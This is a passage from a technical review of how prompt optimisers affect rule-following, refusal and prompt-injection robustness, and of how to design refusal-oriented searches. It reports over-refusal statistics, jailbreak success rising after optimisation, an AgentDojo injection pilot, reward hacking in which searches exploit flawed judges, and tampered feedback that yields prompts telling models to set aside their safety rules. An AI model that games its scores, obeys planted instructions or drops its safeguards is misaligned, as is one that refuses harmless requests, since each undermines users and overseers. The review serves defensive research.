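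They reran the same HotpotQA prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and every reply now contained a readable object:

| HotpotQA result | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable object | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable object | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
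| Net citation regression | 200 | | 22.3 points | 41.6 points | 10.7 points |
| Net citation regression | 1,024 | | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Correctly "UNANSWERABLE" | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Correctly "UNANSWERABLE" | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

With enough room to answer, the model obeyed the content rules about as well as before, and slightly better for citations. The optimisers had also kept the key phrase of each rule in 61 of 63 cases. The other two tasks gave little sign of the model getting worse at following rules either. On SQuAD 2.0, violations of the "UNANSWERABLE" rule fell slightly, and on IFEval the starting prompt already scored 90.8%, so the searches barely changed it.

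With the starting prompt, the model broke the format rule on about 90% of HotpotQA questions, mostly by putting the JSON object inside a code fence, a pair of markers that a program can easily strip. With the optimised prompts, the more common problem was that the model wrote out reasoning before the object. Even with the longer limit, this happened in 26% to 62% of replies, compared with 2.7% for the starting prompt. A program that expected only JSON would fail on all of these replies. The accuracy score did not reveal the problem because the scoring code accepted the first JSON object it found anywhere in the reply.

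This is good evidence against large losses on the content rules, but weak evidence against small ones. Han and Kim had not planned the rerun and did no significance tests on it. They estimate that their design could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more. They also tested only one task model and limited each search to 500 calls to it, so a longer search might find prompts that do more damage.

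### Two attempts to protect the rules

Han and Kim tried two simple safeguards. To count as a success, a safeguard had to cut new violations by at least half and lower accuracy by no more than one point. Neither met both conditions on the question-answering tasks.

One safeguard was a selection gate, which retested the top three prompts from each search and rejected any with a net regression on any rule. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimised candidates and returned the starting prompt every time, so the whole accuracy gain disappeared. The winning prompts from these searches had kept the content rules and roughly tripled accuracy once the model had 1,024 tokens. The gate was so strict that the unchanged starting prompt failed in three runs when Han and Kim compared it with its own earlier results, because one or two answers had changed by chance. The gate also relied on the miscounted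 violations.

The other safeguard operated during the search, scoring any output that broke a rule as zero and identifying the broken rule in the feedback to the proposer model. GEPA's prompts then produced strictly valid JSON 74% of the time, up from 19%, but exact match fell by 6 points. TextGrad's prompts also followed the format better but lost 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six runs. Han and Kim did not establish why no other candidate replaced it, even though it scored only about 5% on HotpotQA under the new scoring because of its code fences.

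Before adding a rule to the score, a developer should therefore check how often the starting prompt breaks it and why. Stripping the code fences before scoring would have given the search a much more useful starting point.

### From written rules to refusal

Han and Kim did not test harmful requests. Answering "UNANSWERABLE" resembles refusal in that the model declines to answer, but the prompt contained an instruction for when to give that answer, and the proposer model nearly always kept it. Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests in training, so the prompt may contain no such instruction to keep. The unanswerable questions also contained no attempt to trick the model.

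In Han and Kim's study, a reply that ran out of tokens counted as a violation. The token limit could have the opposite effect in a jailbreak test, where a reply that stops before the dangerous details may count as safe, even if the model was about to give them.

More direct evidence comes from a search over workflows, which are programs that decide how many times to call a model and how to combine the results. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used AFlow to optimise a workflow for coding accuracy, then tested it on requests for malicious code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions independently and used another call to combine or choose among them. That last step tended to favour the most detailed solution, such as a program that really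 contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

Much of this loss may come from the repeated sampling. If a model refuses 36.3% of the time and its three attempts are independent, it will refuse all three times only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Refusals of the same request are not really independent, so the match is only suggestive. A search that returns one prompt for one call would not cause this particular problem, but a multi-step DSPy program that takes several samples could.

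Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested something closer to prompt optimisation. Without changing the weights, they let agents build up notes from harmless tasks, then added up to three relevant notes to the prompt for each new step. The ASR rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. In one version of the experiment, which gave web-browsing agents harmful tasks, it rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the same amount of neutral description in place of the notes, the figures were 38% and 17%, so the longer prompt did not cause the rise.

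Their explanation is that the notes describe how to carry out a task but never when to stop. BootstrapFewShot also fills prompts with successful runs on ordinary tasks, so it could plausibly have a similar effect. Neither experiment ran an ordinary prompt optimiser, so the losses could be larger or smaller with a prompt from GEPA or MIPROv2. Both experiments still give some support to the erosion account for refusal, but Han and Kim found little erosion of content rules stated explicitly in the prompt.

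### Noisy inputs

Accuracy searches mostly use tidy examples, so the winning prompts might cope badly with typos and odd phrasing. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, built a benchmark called PertBench to find out. It alters the inputs to classification, summarisation and text simplification tasks in nine ways:

| Level | Changes |
|---|---|
| Characters | Typos, changed letters, extra characters |
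| Words | Synonyms, deleted filler words, added neutral words |
| Sentences | A meaningless handle, a paraphrase, a different sentence structure |

A model made the alterations, and a program searched for versions that lowered the score while staying close to the original text. Even so, extra characters had little or no negative effect on any of the three tasks, and in classification they often improved the results.

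Shi and colleagues conclude that prompts from existing optimisers, including APE and EvoPrompt, perform much worse when inputs are altered. EvoPrompt uses a genetic algorithm, in which a model combines and mutates earlier prompts. Its prompts averaged about 50% accuracy on altered inputs from six classification datasets, while handwritten prompts averaged 72.9%.

However, noise does not explain the whole gap. On one dataset with six categories, EvoPrompt's prompt scored 1.5%, far worse than random guessing, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to defects in the prompt. Their main comparison lists scores on altered inputs but not on clean ones, so it does not show how much accuracy each prompt lost to noise. On the other two tasks, EvoPrompt's prompts mostly did better than the handwritten ones with altered inputs. In text simplification, for example, they scored about 45 and 47 on the two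 groups of alterations, compared with about 37 on both for the handwritten prompt.

The proposed remedy, pseudo gradient optimization (PGO), includes noise in the search. In each of five rounds, a model alters some examples, describes how they differ from the originals, and uses the description to revise the prompt. The program keeps the revision that scores best on altered examples. As with TextGrad, the "gradient" is text.

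PGO gave a large improvement on summarisation. Its prompts scored 21 to 22 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, compared with about 17 for EvoPrompt and 15 for the handwritten prompt. The gain over handwritten prompts was small in classification. Shi and colleagues give PGO's average as 73.2%, although the 12 scores they list average 74.3%. Just adding altered examples to the training data gave 72.3%, slightly worse than the handwritten prompts. Shi and colleagues suggest that mixing so many kinds of noise made it hard for the model to identify what to fix.

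All these prompts came from searches with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are mainly of historical interest. More recent tests of typos and rewording, such as Thakur and colleagues', measured how well models handle altered questions, not whether optimisation makes a prompt more fragile. There is therefore little evidence on whether the prompts that current optimisers write are more fragile to noise.

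### Prompt injection and the DSPy pilot

*Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* (Ahamed, June 2026) reports a small but direct test of how an accuracy search affects vulnerability to prompt injection. Imran Ahamed is a co-founder of VEZRAN, which builds AI agents for cybersecurity, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but published the code and raw results.

The pilot used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with tools such as email and a calendar, and an attacker plants instructions in the data that the tools return. Its usual measures are the ASR, clean utility and utility under attack. *RAISED* (2026) defines clean utility as the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack as the share it completes when there is one. Ahamed reports security, which is the share of attacks that fail, so a higher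 score is safer.

Ahamed optimised the prompt of a GPT-4o mini agent using generated questions about an inbox, calendar and files. The score measured only whether answers were correct, and the training data contained no attacks. Ahamed then tested the agent on only five user tasks and one injection task, under two kinds of attack. The full benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through an agent's stored memory.

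The unoptimised agent completed none of the user tasks. On a simple attack, BootstrapFewShot raised utility to 60% and kept security at 100%. On the harder "important_instructions" attack, security fell from 80% to 60% in the first run with both BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2. Ahamed ranked BootstrapFewShot first, then MIPROv2 and GEPA.

Ahamed then repeated the experiment with two more random seeds and withdrew the ranking. Averaged over three seeds, security on the harder attack was 60% for BootstrapFewShot, which had originally ranked first, and 73% for both MIPROv2 and GEPA. All three still scored below the unoptimised agent's 80%.

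With five tasks and three seeds, each optimiser has only 15 results. Security of 80% means that 12 of the 15 attacks failed, 73% means 11 and 60% means nine. MIPROv2 and GEPA were each worse than the baseline by one attack, and BootstrapFewShot was worse by three. If the 15 results were independent, a gap of three or more in either direction would occur by chance about 43% of the time. They are not independent, because the same five tasks appear under every seed.

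Ahamed reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5 and calls the trend suggestive. Deviations of that size are normal for yes-or-no results at these rates, since √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 and √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49, so they do not show that the agents were unusually erratic. However, 15 results are too few to measure a difference of 7 or even 20 points.

Ahamed planned a larger run within four to six weeks, with all four AgentDojo task suites and more attacks, but no such run seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The benchmark's listing on PyPI, an index of Python software, now describes it as an "open mission-assurance commons" for AI agents.

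### Why a failing agent can look secure

Even a much larger version of this pilot would be hard to interpret with the same baseline. To carry out a planted instruction, an agent has to open the message that contains it, treat the text as an order and use the right tool correctly. The attack fails if the agent cannot find the message, or if it tries to forward the user's contacts but gets the tool call wrong. Ahamed observed that the unoptimised agent wasn't being tricked, because it wasn't really doing anything.

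Suppose the starting agent reads the planted text in 40% of runs and follows the instruction in half of those. Its ASR is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. After optimisation it works properly and reads the text in 90% of runs, but follows the instruction in only 30% of those, so its ASR is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. Security has fallen from 80% to 73%, the same fall as in the pilot for MIPROv2 and GEPA, even though the agent is now better at resisting instructions it reads. The pilot's figures fit this account as well as they fit a real loss of resistance.

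A fair test would start with an agent that can already complete the tasks. This should be possible, because *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a critique of such benchmarks, reports that GPT-4o with no defence completed about 50% of the tasks in the same AgentDojo suite under a different attack. If the test also recorded whether the agent opened the planted message, the tester could calculate how often the agent obeyed instructions it had seen.

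Reporting utility beside ASR, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends, is a minimum, but utility under attack is an imperfect measure. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the planted instruction overwrites the payment details. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a good result on both measures can also hide a failure. A model can avoid executing a planted instruction either by treating it as ordinary data or by dropping it. If a user asks for a full translation of an email, a model that silently leaves out the suspicious line is secure but has not done what the user asked.

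The problem also occurs outside injection. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which an agent went from safe to unsafe after they added its notes to the prompt. On household tasks, they attributed between 18% and 39% of these changes, depending on the model, mainly to the notes fixing the format of the agent's output. In those cases, the agent had been safe only because its broken output stopped it from finishing the task. On web-browsing tasks, the share was at most 17%. Most of the changes had other causes, so the agent's earlier inability to finish tasks explains only part of the rise in ASR.

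Counting refusals separately helps distinguish these causes. In the workflow experiment, the refusal rate fell by 31 points and the ASR rose by 29, so nearly all the lost refusals seem to have become successful attacks. Shao and colleagues found a different pattern when a coding agent stored strategies from its past work. Its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, but the ASR rose only from 0.6% to 20.6%. If the two categories do not overlap, about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. The ASR alone would understate how much less often the agent refused, and a more capable model might succeed where this one failed.

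## Changing the score from accuracy to refusal

The same loop of proposing, running, scoring and selecting prompts can target refusal instead of accuracy. But the developer has to change how the program labels outputs, which requests it uses, how it combines the results into one score and how often it replaces the examples.

| | Search for accuracy | Search for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Comparison with a known answer | A judge's verdict on harm or refusal |
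| Data | Questions from the task | Attacks, plus harmless requests that the model should answer |
| Aggregate | Average over the examples | Result on the kind of attack that works best |
| Useful life of the examples | Usually long | Until attackers change their methods |

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), on replacing the model in a working system, describes using an ordinary optimiser, MIPROv2, for a similar goal, finding a prompt that would make a model decline to answer when it lacked information. In half of the HotpotQA training examples, the passages were unrelated to the question and the right answer was "I don't know". MIPROv2 produced a new prompt with three of the six scores tested, including one that measured word overlap with the right answer. With the other three, it returned the starting prompt. Those three seem to have included the most direct score, which checked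 only whether the model had correctly said "I don't know".

*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that DSPy optimisers also work in the opposite direction, making models' answers more dangerous when rewarded for harmful output.

### A judge instead of an answer key

A program can check a maths answer by comparing it with the correct one, but a judge has to read a long reply about household chemicals to decide whether it would help a poisoner. The judge can look for harm or for refusal, and a prompt search needs both checks. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains why, using LlamaGuard-3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. If a model refuses a harmless question, LlamaGuard-3 correctly labels the refusal as safe, so it does not detect the over-refusal. The study therefore used LlamaGuard-3 on replies to attacks and looked for stock refusal phrases in replies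 to harmless requests.

Many replies are neither a clear refusal nor full help. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) rate each reply on whether it makes the harmful act seem legitimate and whether it enables someone to carry it out. Compared with human raters, their judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse errors. It compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from open models, some to plain harmful requests and some to jailbreaks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. One judge's accuracy on replies to plain requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model wrote them. Adding judges might not help, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

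These figures exaggerate the error rate on typical replies. The human labellers saw only replies that a different judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the many plain refusals that are easy to recognise. But a prompt search is likely to produce difficult cases too, and it selects prompts by how the judge labels the replies.

Both kinds of error affect which prompt scores highest. If a judge flags careful, harmless replies, a prompt that produces curt refusals will outscore one that produces useful warnings. If it passes harmful replies written in a certain style, a prompt that produces that style will score highest. Suppose a model helps with 40 of 100 attacks, and the judge normally misses 5% of harmful replies but 60% of those that begin with an apology. With the original prompt, the judge counts the 60 real refusals plus two harmful replies it missed, for a score of 62.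 A new prompt makes the model apologise before it helps, but the model still helps with 40 attacks. The judge now misses 24 of those replies, so the score rises to 84.

Judge models can favour a reply just because it apologises. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judge models pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apology. The right verdict was a tie, but most judges preferred the apologetic version, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. One judge preferred the version without the apology, and another was nearly unaffected. When the two replies came from different models, adding an apology to one model's replies changed that model's win rate by at most about 15 percentage points. The judges are now old, and they compared replies rather than scoring each one separately, so the size of the effect in a current prompt search is uncertain.

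A search can also improve its score through errors in the surrounding program. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search for a better judge of code quality. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the search tried to reduce its average distance from the reference ratings. One candidate replaced all the grading instructions with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the program filled in a 3 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search kept the placeholder.

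The same thing can happen in a refusal search if the program counts a missing verdict as safe. A judge may refuse to process a harmful reply, so the most harmful replies are the most likely to have no verdict. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) avoids this by reporting the judge's abstentions separately from its verdicts.

Wahi recommends letting mechanical checks overrule the judge, for example by rejecting any prompt that makes the output unreadable. Wahi also includes test cases that no system can pass legitimately, so that a perfect score is evidence of a fault. In a refusal search, a developer could include the same question twice, once labelled for refusal and once for an answer. With the task model's temperature at 0, no prompt should satisfy both labels. Wahi's evidence comes from running such systems in production, with 9 to 100 cases per test suite,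 so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

The exploit is often visible in the winning prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one task, the model had to link words through common phrases and then list possible faults in its links. A judge read the whole reply, so the model could score higher by leaving out the faults. Across the three tasks, GEPA generally raised the flawed score while a separate measure of true quality fell. The prompts that most reliably caused the cheating usually described it in plain language.

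Biddulph and Carroll then had a model delete those passages. The flawed score fell, true quality rose and the cheating became less common. However, they told this model which exploit to remove, and in most of their searches they had told the proposer model to look for exploits. A developer who doesn't already know the exploit may find it harder to spot, because an instruction such as "always begin with an apology" can look like ordinary politeness.

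An undetected exploit in a system prompt also affects every later conversation that uses the prompt, whereas a badly chosen output affects only one answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares exploits that arise from changing a model's weights, choosing among its outputs or revising its prompt.

### Harmless requests in the data

Suppose the data contain only m attacks, and let r(p, a) be 1 if the model refuses attack a under prompt p and 0 otherwise. The average refusal rate is

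A(p) = (1/m) · [r(p, a₁) + … + r(p, aₘ)]

If this is the whole score, the prompt "Refuse every request" can reach 1, the highest possible value, so a prompt that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones cannot score higher.

To prevent this, the developer can add harmless requests and give credit for answering them. If O(p) is the over-refusal rate, a simple score with equal weights is

S(p) = ½ · A(p) + ½ · [1 − O(p)]

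A prompt that refuses everything now scores 0.5, as does one that refuses nothing. A prompt that refuses 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests scores 0.925. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) similarly treats defence as a classification problem with one term for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) also adds a refusal score to a helpfulness score. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024), putting more weight on refusal made attacks less successful but ordinary performance worse.

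The program should calculate the refusal rate on attacks and the answer rate on harmless requests separately before combining them. If it instead averages over 90 attacks and 10 harmless requests together, a prompt that refuses everything scores 90%. A prompt that refuses 80 of the attacks and answers all 10 harmless requests gets the same score, although it is far more useful.

Ordinary safety wording can cause over-refusal too. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested four system prompts on Qwen3-8B, ranging from one that put helpfulness first to one that asked the model to refuse. Prompts that stressed safety made the model refuse more harmless questions, though never all of them. In their main comparison, a prompt-based baseline raised the average refusal rate on harmless questions from 33% to 46% for Llama 3 and from 15% to 23% for Qwen3, but lowered it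 slightly for Gemma 2. All three models refused about 99% of malicious requests with or without the baseline, so a score based only on those requests would have shown almost no change.

The choice of harmless requests matters as well. If a prompt makes a model refuse anything containing the word "kill", the model will still answer questions about recipes and holidays, so those questions won't reveal the problem. The data also need questions that look dangerous but are not, such as "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which Qi and colleagues use. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) describes two public collections of such questions. XSTest has 250 safe questions written by hand and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, and OR-Bench has 80,000 model-written requests that only seem toxic.

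OR-Bench and XSTest may measure different things. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' over-refusal on its own generated questions with their results on existing tests. Its results agreed well with those from OR-Bench but had a weak negative correlation with those from XSTest. A prompt search that uses only OR-Bench or only XSTest could therefore reduce one kind of over-refusal and miss another.

A developer can also mention a borderline question in the instructions to the proposer model. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) does this with a question about killing a Python process, which the model must still answer under the new prompt. This may lead to better candidate prompts, but the developer can tell whether they work only by including such questions in the scored examples.

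Jailbreaks have a recognisable form as well as harmful content. Many use role-play or encoded text, for example. If every attack in the data uses role-play and every harmless request is plain, a prompt that refuses all role-play will get a perfect score. It will then refuse to help a child write a pirate story. The data should include all four combinations of form and content:

| | Plain wording | Wording typical of an attack |
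|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless request | Answer | Answer |

The bottom right cell is the easiest to forget. Maple and colleagues found that three of the five larger models in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to the same harmful requests in plain words. The models may have refused because of the jailbreak's form, they may have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judges may have made mistakes.

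Research on defences that change a model's weights shows how strong this effect can be. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding a single word common in attacks to a harmless task raised refusal rates by 40% to 50%. After training, some models also refused a harmless task much more often when it came second in a message. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that training on harmless examples similar to the text that triggers refusals reduced over-refusal, and recommends using such examples rather than generic harmless data alone. Neither study tested a prompt search, but a search that scores prompts on the same narrow set of examples cannot distinguish a good rule from a crude one.

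Even with good data, refusing attacks may conflict with answering harmless requests. In *SSP-Bench*, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more borderline harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless requests. This compares different models, so it doesn't show that improving one model's prompt must involve the same trade-off.

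### Average attacks and chosen attacks

In an accuracy search, the average score is a sensible summary because users don't normally choose questions to make the model fail. If 5% of customers ask about refunds, a prompt that handles refunds badly affects about 5% of customers. But an attacker who finds a kind of jailbreak that the model handles badly can use it every time.

The two situations call for different objectives. If attacks come from a fixed distribution D, the best prompt is

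p_avg = argmax over p of E[r(p, a)], with a drawn from D

where E is the average over attacks from D. If the attacker can choose any attack in a set 𝒜, the best prompt is

p_worst = argmax over p of min over a in 𝒜 of r(p, a)

The inner minimum is a prompt's score under the attack that works best against it, and the search selects the prompt for which this score is highest.

The worst-case objective is too strict to guide a search if r is 0 or 1 for each attack, because one successful attack gives a prompt a score of 0 and nearly every candidate will tie at 0. A more useful version groups attacks into families, such as role-play or encoding, and calculates a refusal rate Rₖ(p) for each family k. The search can then maximise the lowest of these rates.

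Suppose there are four families and two candidate prompts:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt X refuses | 95% | 95% | 95% | 20% | 76.25% | 20% |
| Prompt Y refuses | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

X's mean score is 2.25 points higher than Y's, so a search that maximises the mean would return X. But an attacker who can choose the attack family will use the fourth against X and succeed 80% of the time. That is about three times the success rate against Y, which is 26% for every family.

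Y is not always the better choice. If a share q of attacks comes from family 4 and the rest from the others, X refuses

95 · (1 − q) + 20 · q = 95 − 75q

per cent of them. This is higher than 74% as long as q is below 0.28. If most attackers copy old jailbreaks from families 1 to 3, X stops many more of them. Y is better against people who look for weak points, and such people may also publish what they find, which would push q towards 1. The developer therefore has to decide which attackers matter most. For harmless requests the average remains suitable, since ordinary users are not trying to get refused.

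The lowest family rate can still make a prompt look too strong, because an attacker may try more than one family on the same request. If the attempts are independent, trying all four succeeds at least once

1 − 0.95³ × 0.20 ≈ 83%

of the time against X, and 1 − 0.74⁴ ≈ 70% of the time against Y. Y is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 54 points to 13. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder to get past a model than others. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds, as well as the rate for the best single variant. Different variants may succeed on different requests, so the first figure can be much higher.

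Results vary widely between families of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested defences for Vicuna-7B, an old open model, against a search that assembled attacks from fixed sentences. These attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no defence, and a fixed system prompt that encouraged refusal made no measurable difference. A separate guard model that screened inputs and outputs cut the rate to 3%. A second family of attacks, in which a model rewrote its own attempts, got past the guard model 19% of the time with one thirtieth of the search budget.

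Averages across systems also hide large differences. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% on plain harmful requests to 18.7% under attack, averaged over eight open models. For the three smaller models, the average increase was about 21 points. Role-play, ready-made templates and requests wrapped in a set format were among the most effective attacks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that, for defences of this kind, a claim of 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

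A search can measure refusal only on the attacks it includes. The lowest refusal rate among known attack families is an upper limit on the true worst-case rate, because the model could refuse a new family less often. RPO, the method in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), includes the attacker in the objective to try to get closer to the true worst case.

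The lowest rate is also noisier than the mean. Suppose the true refusal rate under a prompt is 74% for each of four attack families, and the developer tests the prompt on 50 attacks from each. The standard error for each family is about 6 points, and the lowest of the four measured rates will average about 68%. A developer who scores prompts by their worst family therefore needs more examples per family than one who uses the mean.

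DSPy's optimisers average the metric over the examples, so a developer can't write the lowest refusal rate across families directly into the metric. The developer can instead run the search as usual, save all the candidates, and choose the one whose lowest refusal rate across families is highest on the validation set. GEPA suits this approach because it keeps a varied pool of candidates. The developer can also give more weight to the family with the lowest refusal rate and run the search again.

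### Attacks that change over time

The answer to a maths problem doesn't change, so the problem remains a useful example until models can solve it too easily. A collection of jailbreaks loses value faster, because people invent new ones and developers train models to refuse the old ones.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's miss rate changes over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

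Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. When a completely new kind appears, the detector labels it as harmless and is then retrained on that wrong label. To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues also checked whether a suspicious message made a model answer questions that it should refuse. This check missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some new ones that the detector missed.

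The *JailbreaksOverTime* experiment probably understates the problem for a current system. Its data are three years old, and it assumes that the people who wrote the jailbreaks did not know about the detector. Adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence, are a harder test. A prompt with a general rule might last longer than one with a list of known tricks, but the experiment used a trained classifier and did not test this.

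In an accuracy search, a random split between training and test examples is usually enough. But jailbreaks often share a template, so a random split will put near-copies in both sets, and the test will measure how well the prompt handles known attacks. A better test uses attacks that appeared after those in the training set, or a whole family of attacks left out of training. If a model with the optimised prompt refuses 40% of attacks from a held-out family but 95% from the families used in the search, the search has mostly fitted the prompt to those families.

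The task model can change too. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) used a prompt search to protect a model from untrusted text, scoring protection and ordinary answer quality together. Protection roughly tripled with little loss of quality. The method needs no training, but each new model requires a new search, which gives developers a second reason to keep the search program and its data ready to run again.

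### How the choice of score affected refusal

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao and colleagues ran the same search with different scores and measured how refusal changed. They used TextGrad, with GPT-4.1 as both task model and proposer model, and started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The search ran for 50 steps, with ten training requests at each step. All the requests in the main runs came from HarmBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests, and another 300 HarmBench requests formed the test set.

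Their measure was the change in ASR,

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

where ASR₀ is the rate with the starting prompt and ASRₜ is the rate after step t. The maximum means that one bad step determines the result, even if later prompts were safer. Zhao and colleagues chose it because a developer could stop the search at any step.

| Score given to TextGrad | ASR at start | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|
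| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −0.02 |
| A different reward model | 8% | 24% | +0.16 |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% | +0.18 |
| Tampered feedback that rewarded harm | 7% | 54% | +0.48 |

The changes do not always match the other two columns exactly because of rounding.

The helpfulness and correctness scores came from the same reward model, a model trained to rate replies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its helpfulness score already took harmlessness into account, so a safe reply could score well. But a refusal to give instructions contains no correct instructions, so a correctness score can easily be higher for a model that complies. Scoring accuracy on harmful requests is therefore risky. A developer could do this by accident by building the training set from customer messages without removing or relabelling the harmful ones.

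With tampered feedback, TextGrad still had instructions to make the prompt more helpful, but the scores it received measured harm. The resulting prompts contained instructions to set aside the model's safety rules. Another optimiser, Trace, produced almost the same increase, 0.45. With GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4.1, the ASR rose from about 1% to 24%, so a model that starts out safer can still lose much of its resistance.

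These experiments show that the choice of score can greatly increase or decrease refusal, but they do not show what happens in an ordinary accuracy search, because every training request in the main runs was harmful. Taking the worst of 50 steps also produces some increase by chance. If the true ASR stayed at 7% and the 50 measurements were independent, the highest would be about 10% on average. This effect is much too small to explain increases of 0.16 or more. But Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the gap between 0.16 and 0.18 means little.

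There is also some doubt about the ASR figures, which come from the HarmBench classifier and a few fixed rules. The classifier is one of the four judges that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, with accuracies of 45% and 58% on replies to plain harmful requests. Some of the replies it counted as successful attacks may therefore have been harmless. The prompts from the tampered runs support the main finding independently of the judge, because they openly tell the model not to refuse.

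### Protecting the feedback

An attacker may not need access to the scoring program. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only add text, disguised as feedback, to the training requests. With the helpfulness score, ASR had not increased before, but now it rose by 0.23. Combined with the correctness score, the planted text raised ASR by 0.48, as much as direct control of the feedback did.

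In a more realistic run, where only 10% of the training requests came from HarmBench and most of the others were harmless, ASR rose by 0.10. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the fall of 0.02 in the original helpfulness run, but that run used only harmful requests. Without an untampered run on the mixed data, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the planted text.

They then marked the beginning and end of each request, so that the proposer model could tell untrusted text from real feedback. This cut the increase from 0.23 to 0.07 and did not lower the average helpfulness score. The defence adds only a few tokens, but they tested it against an attacker who had not adjusted to it.

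A refusal search needs this protection more than most accuracy searches do, because its training data include text that people wrote to manipulate language models, and both the proposer model and the judge have to read it. Even if nobody is attacking the search itself, a jailbreak in the training data may influence the proposer as it writes a defence against it.

Marking the text helps the proposer model interpret what it reads, but it can't correct a false score. To deal with false scores, Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent scores and investigating large disagreements between them, but they did not test this. They also suggest treating a drop in the average helpfulness score as a possible warning. The average was 0.57 in the run with planted text and 0.61 in the clean run. However, a developer would need a clean run for comparison, and a difference this small could have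 a cause other than planted text.

Limiting what each part of the system can do gives protection that does not depend on a model detecting the attack. In the system Wahi describes in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the model that writes a new prompt cannot run tests, read files or put the prompt into use. A separate program runs the tests and applies only changes that pass both the mechanical checks and a model's review. The models that diagnose errors and write prompts receive only the training cases, so they cannot copy answers from the test set. However, Wahi found that the model that writes prompts can learn over several attempts to satisfy the reviewer without solving the task, because it retains the reviewer's reasons for rejecting earlier drafts. The system therefore restores the last working prompt after three failed attempts.

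## Searching for a defensive prompt

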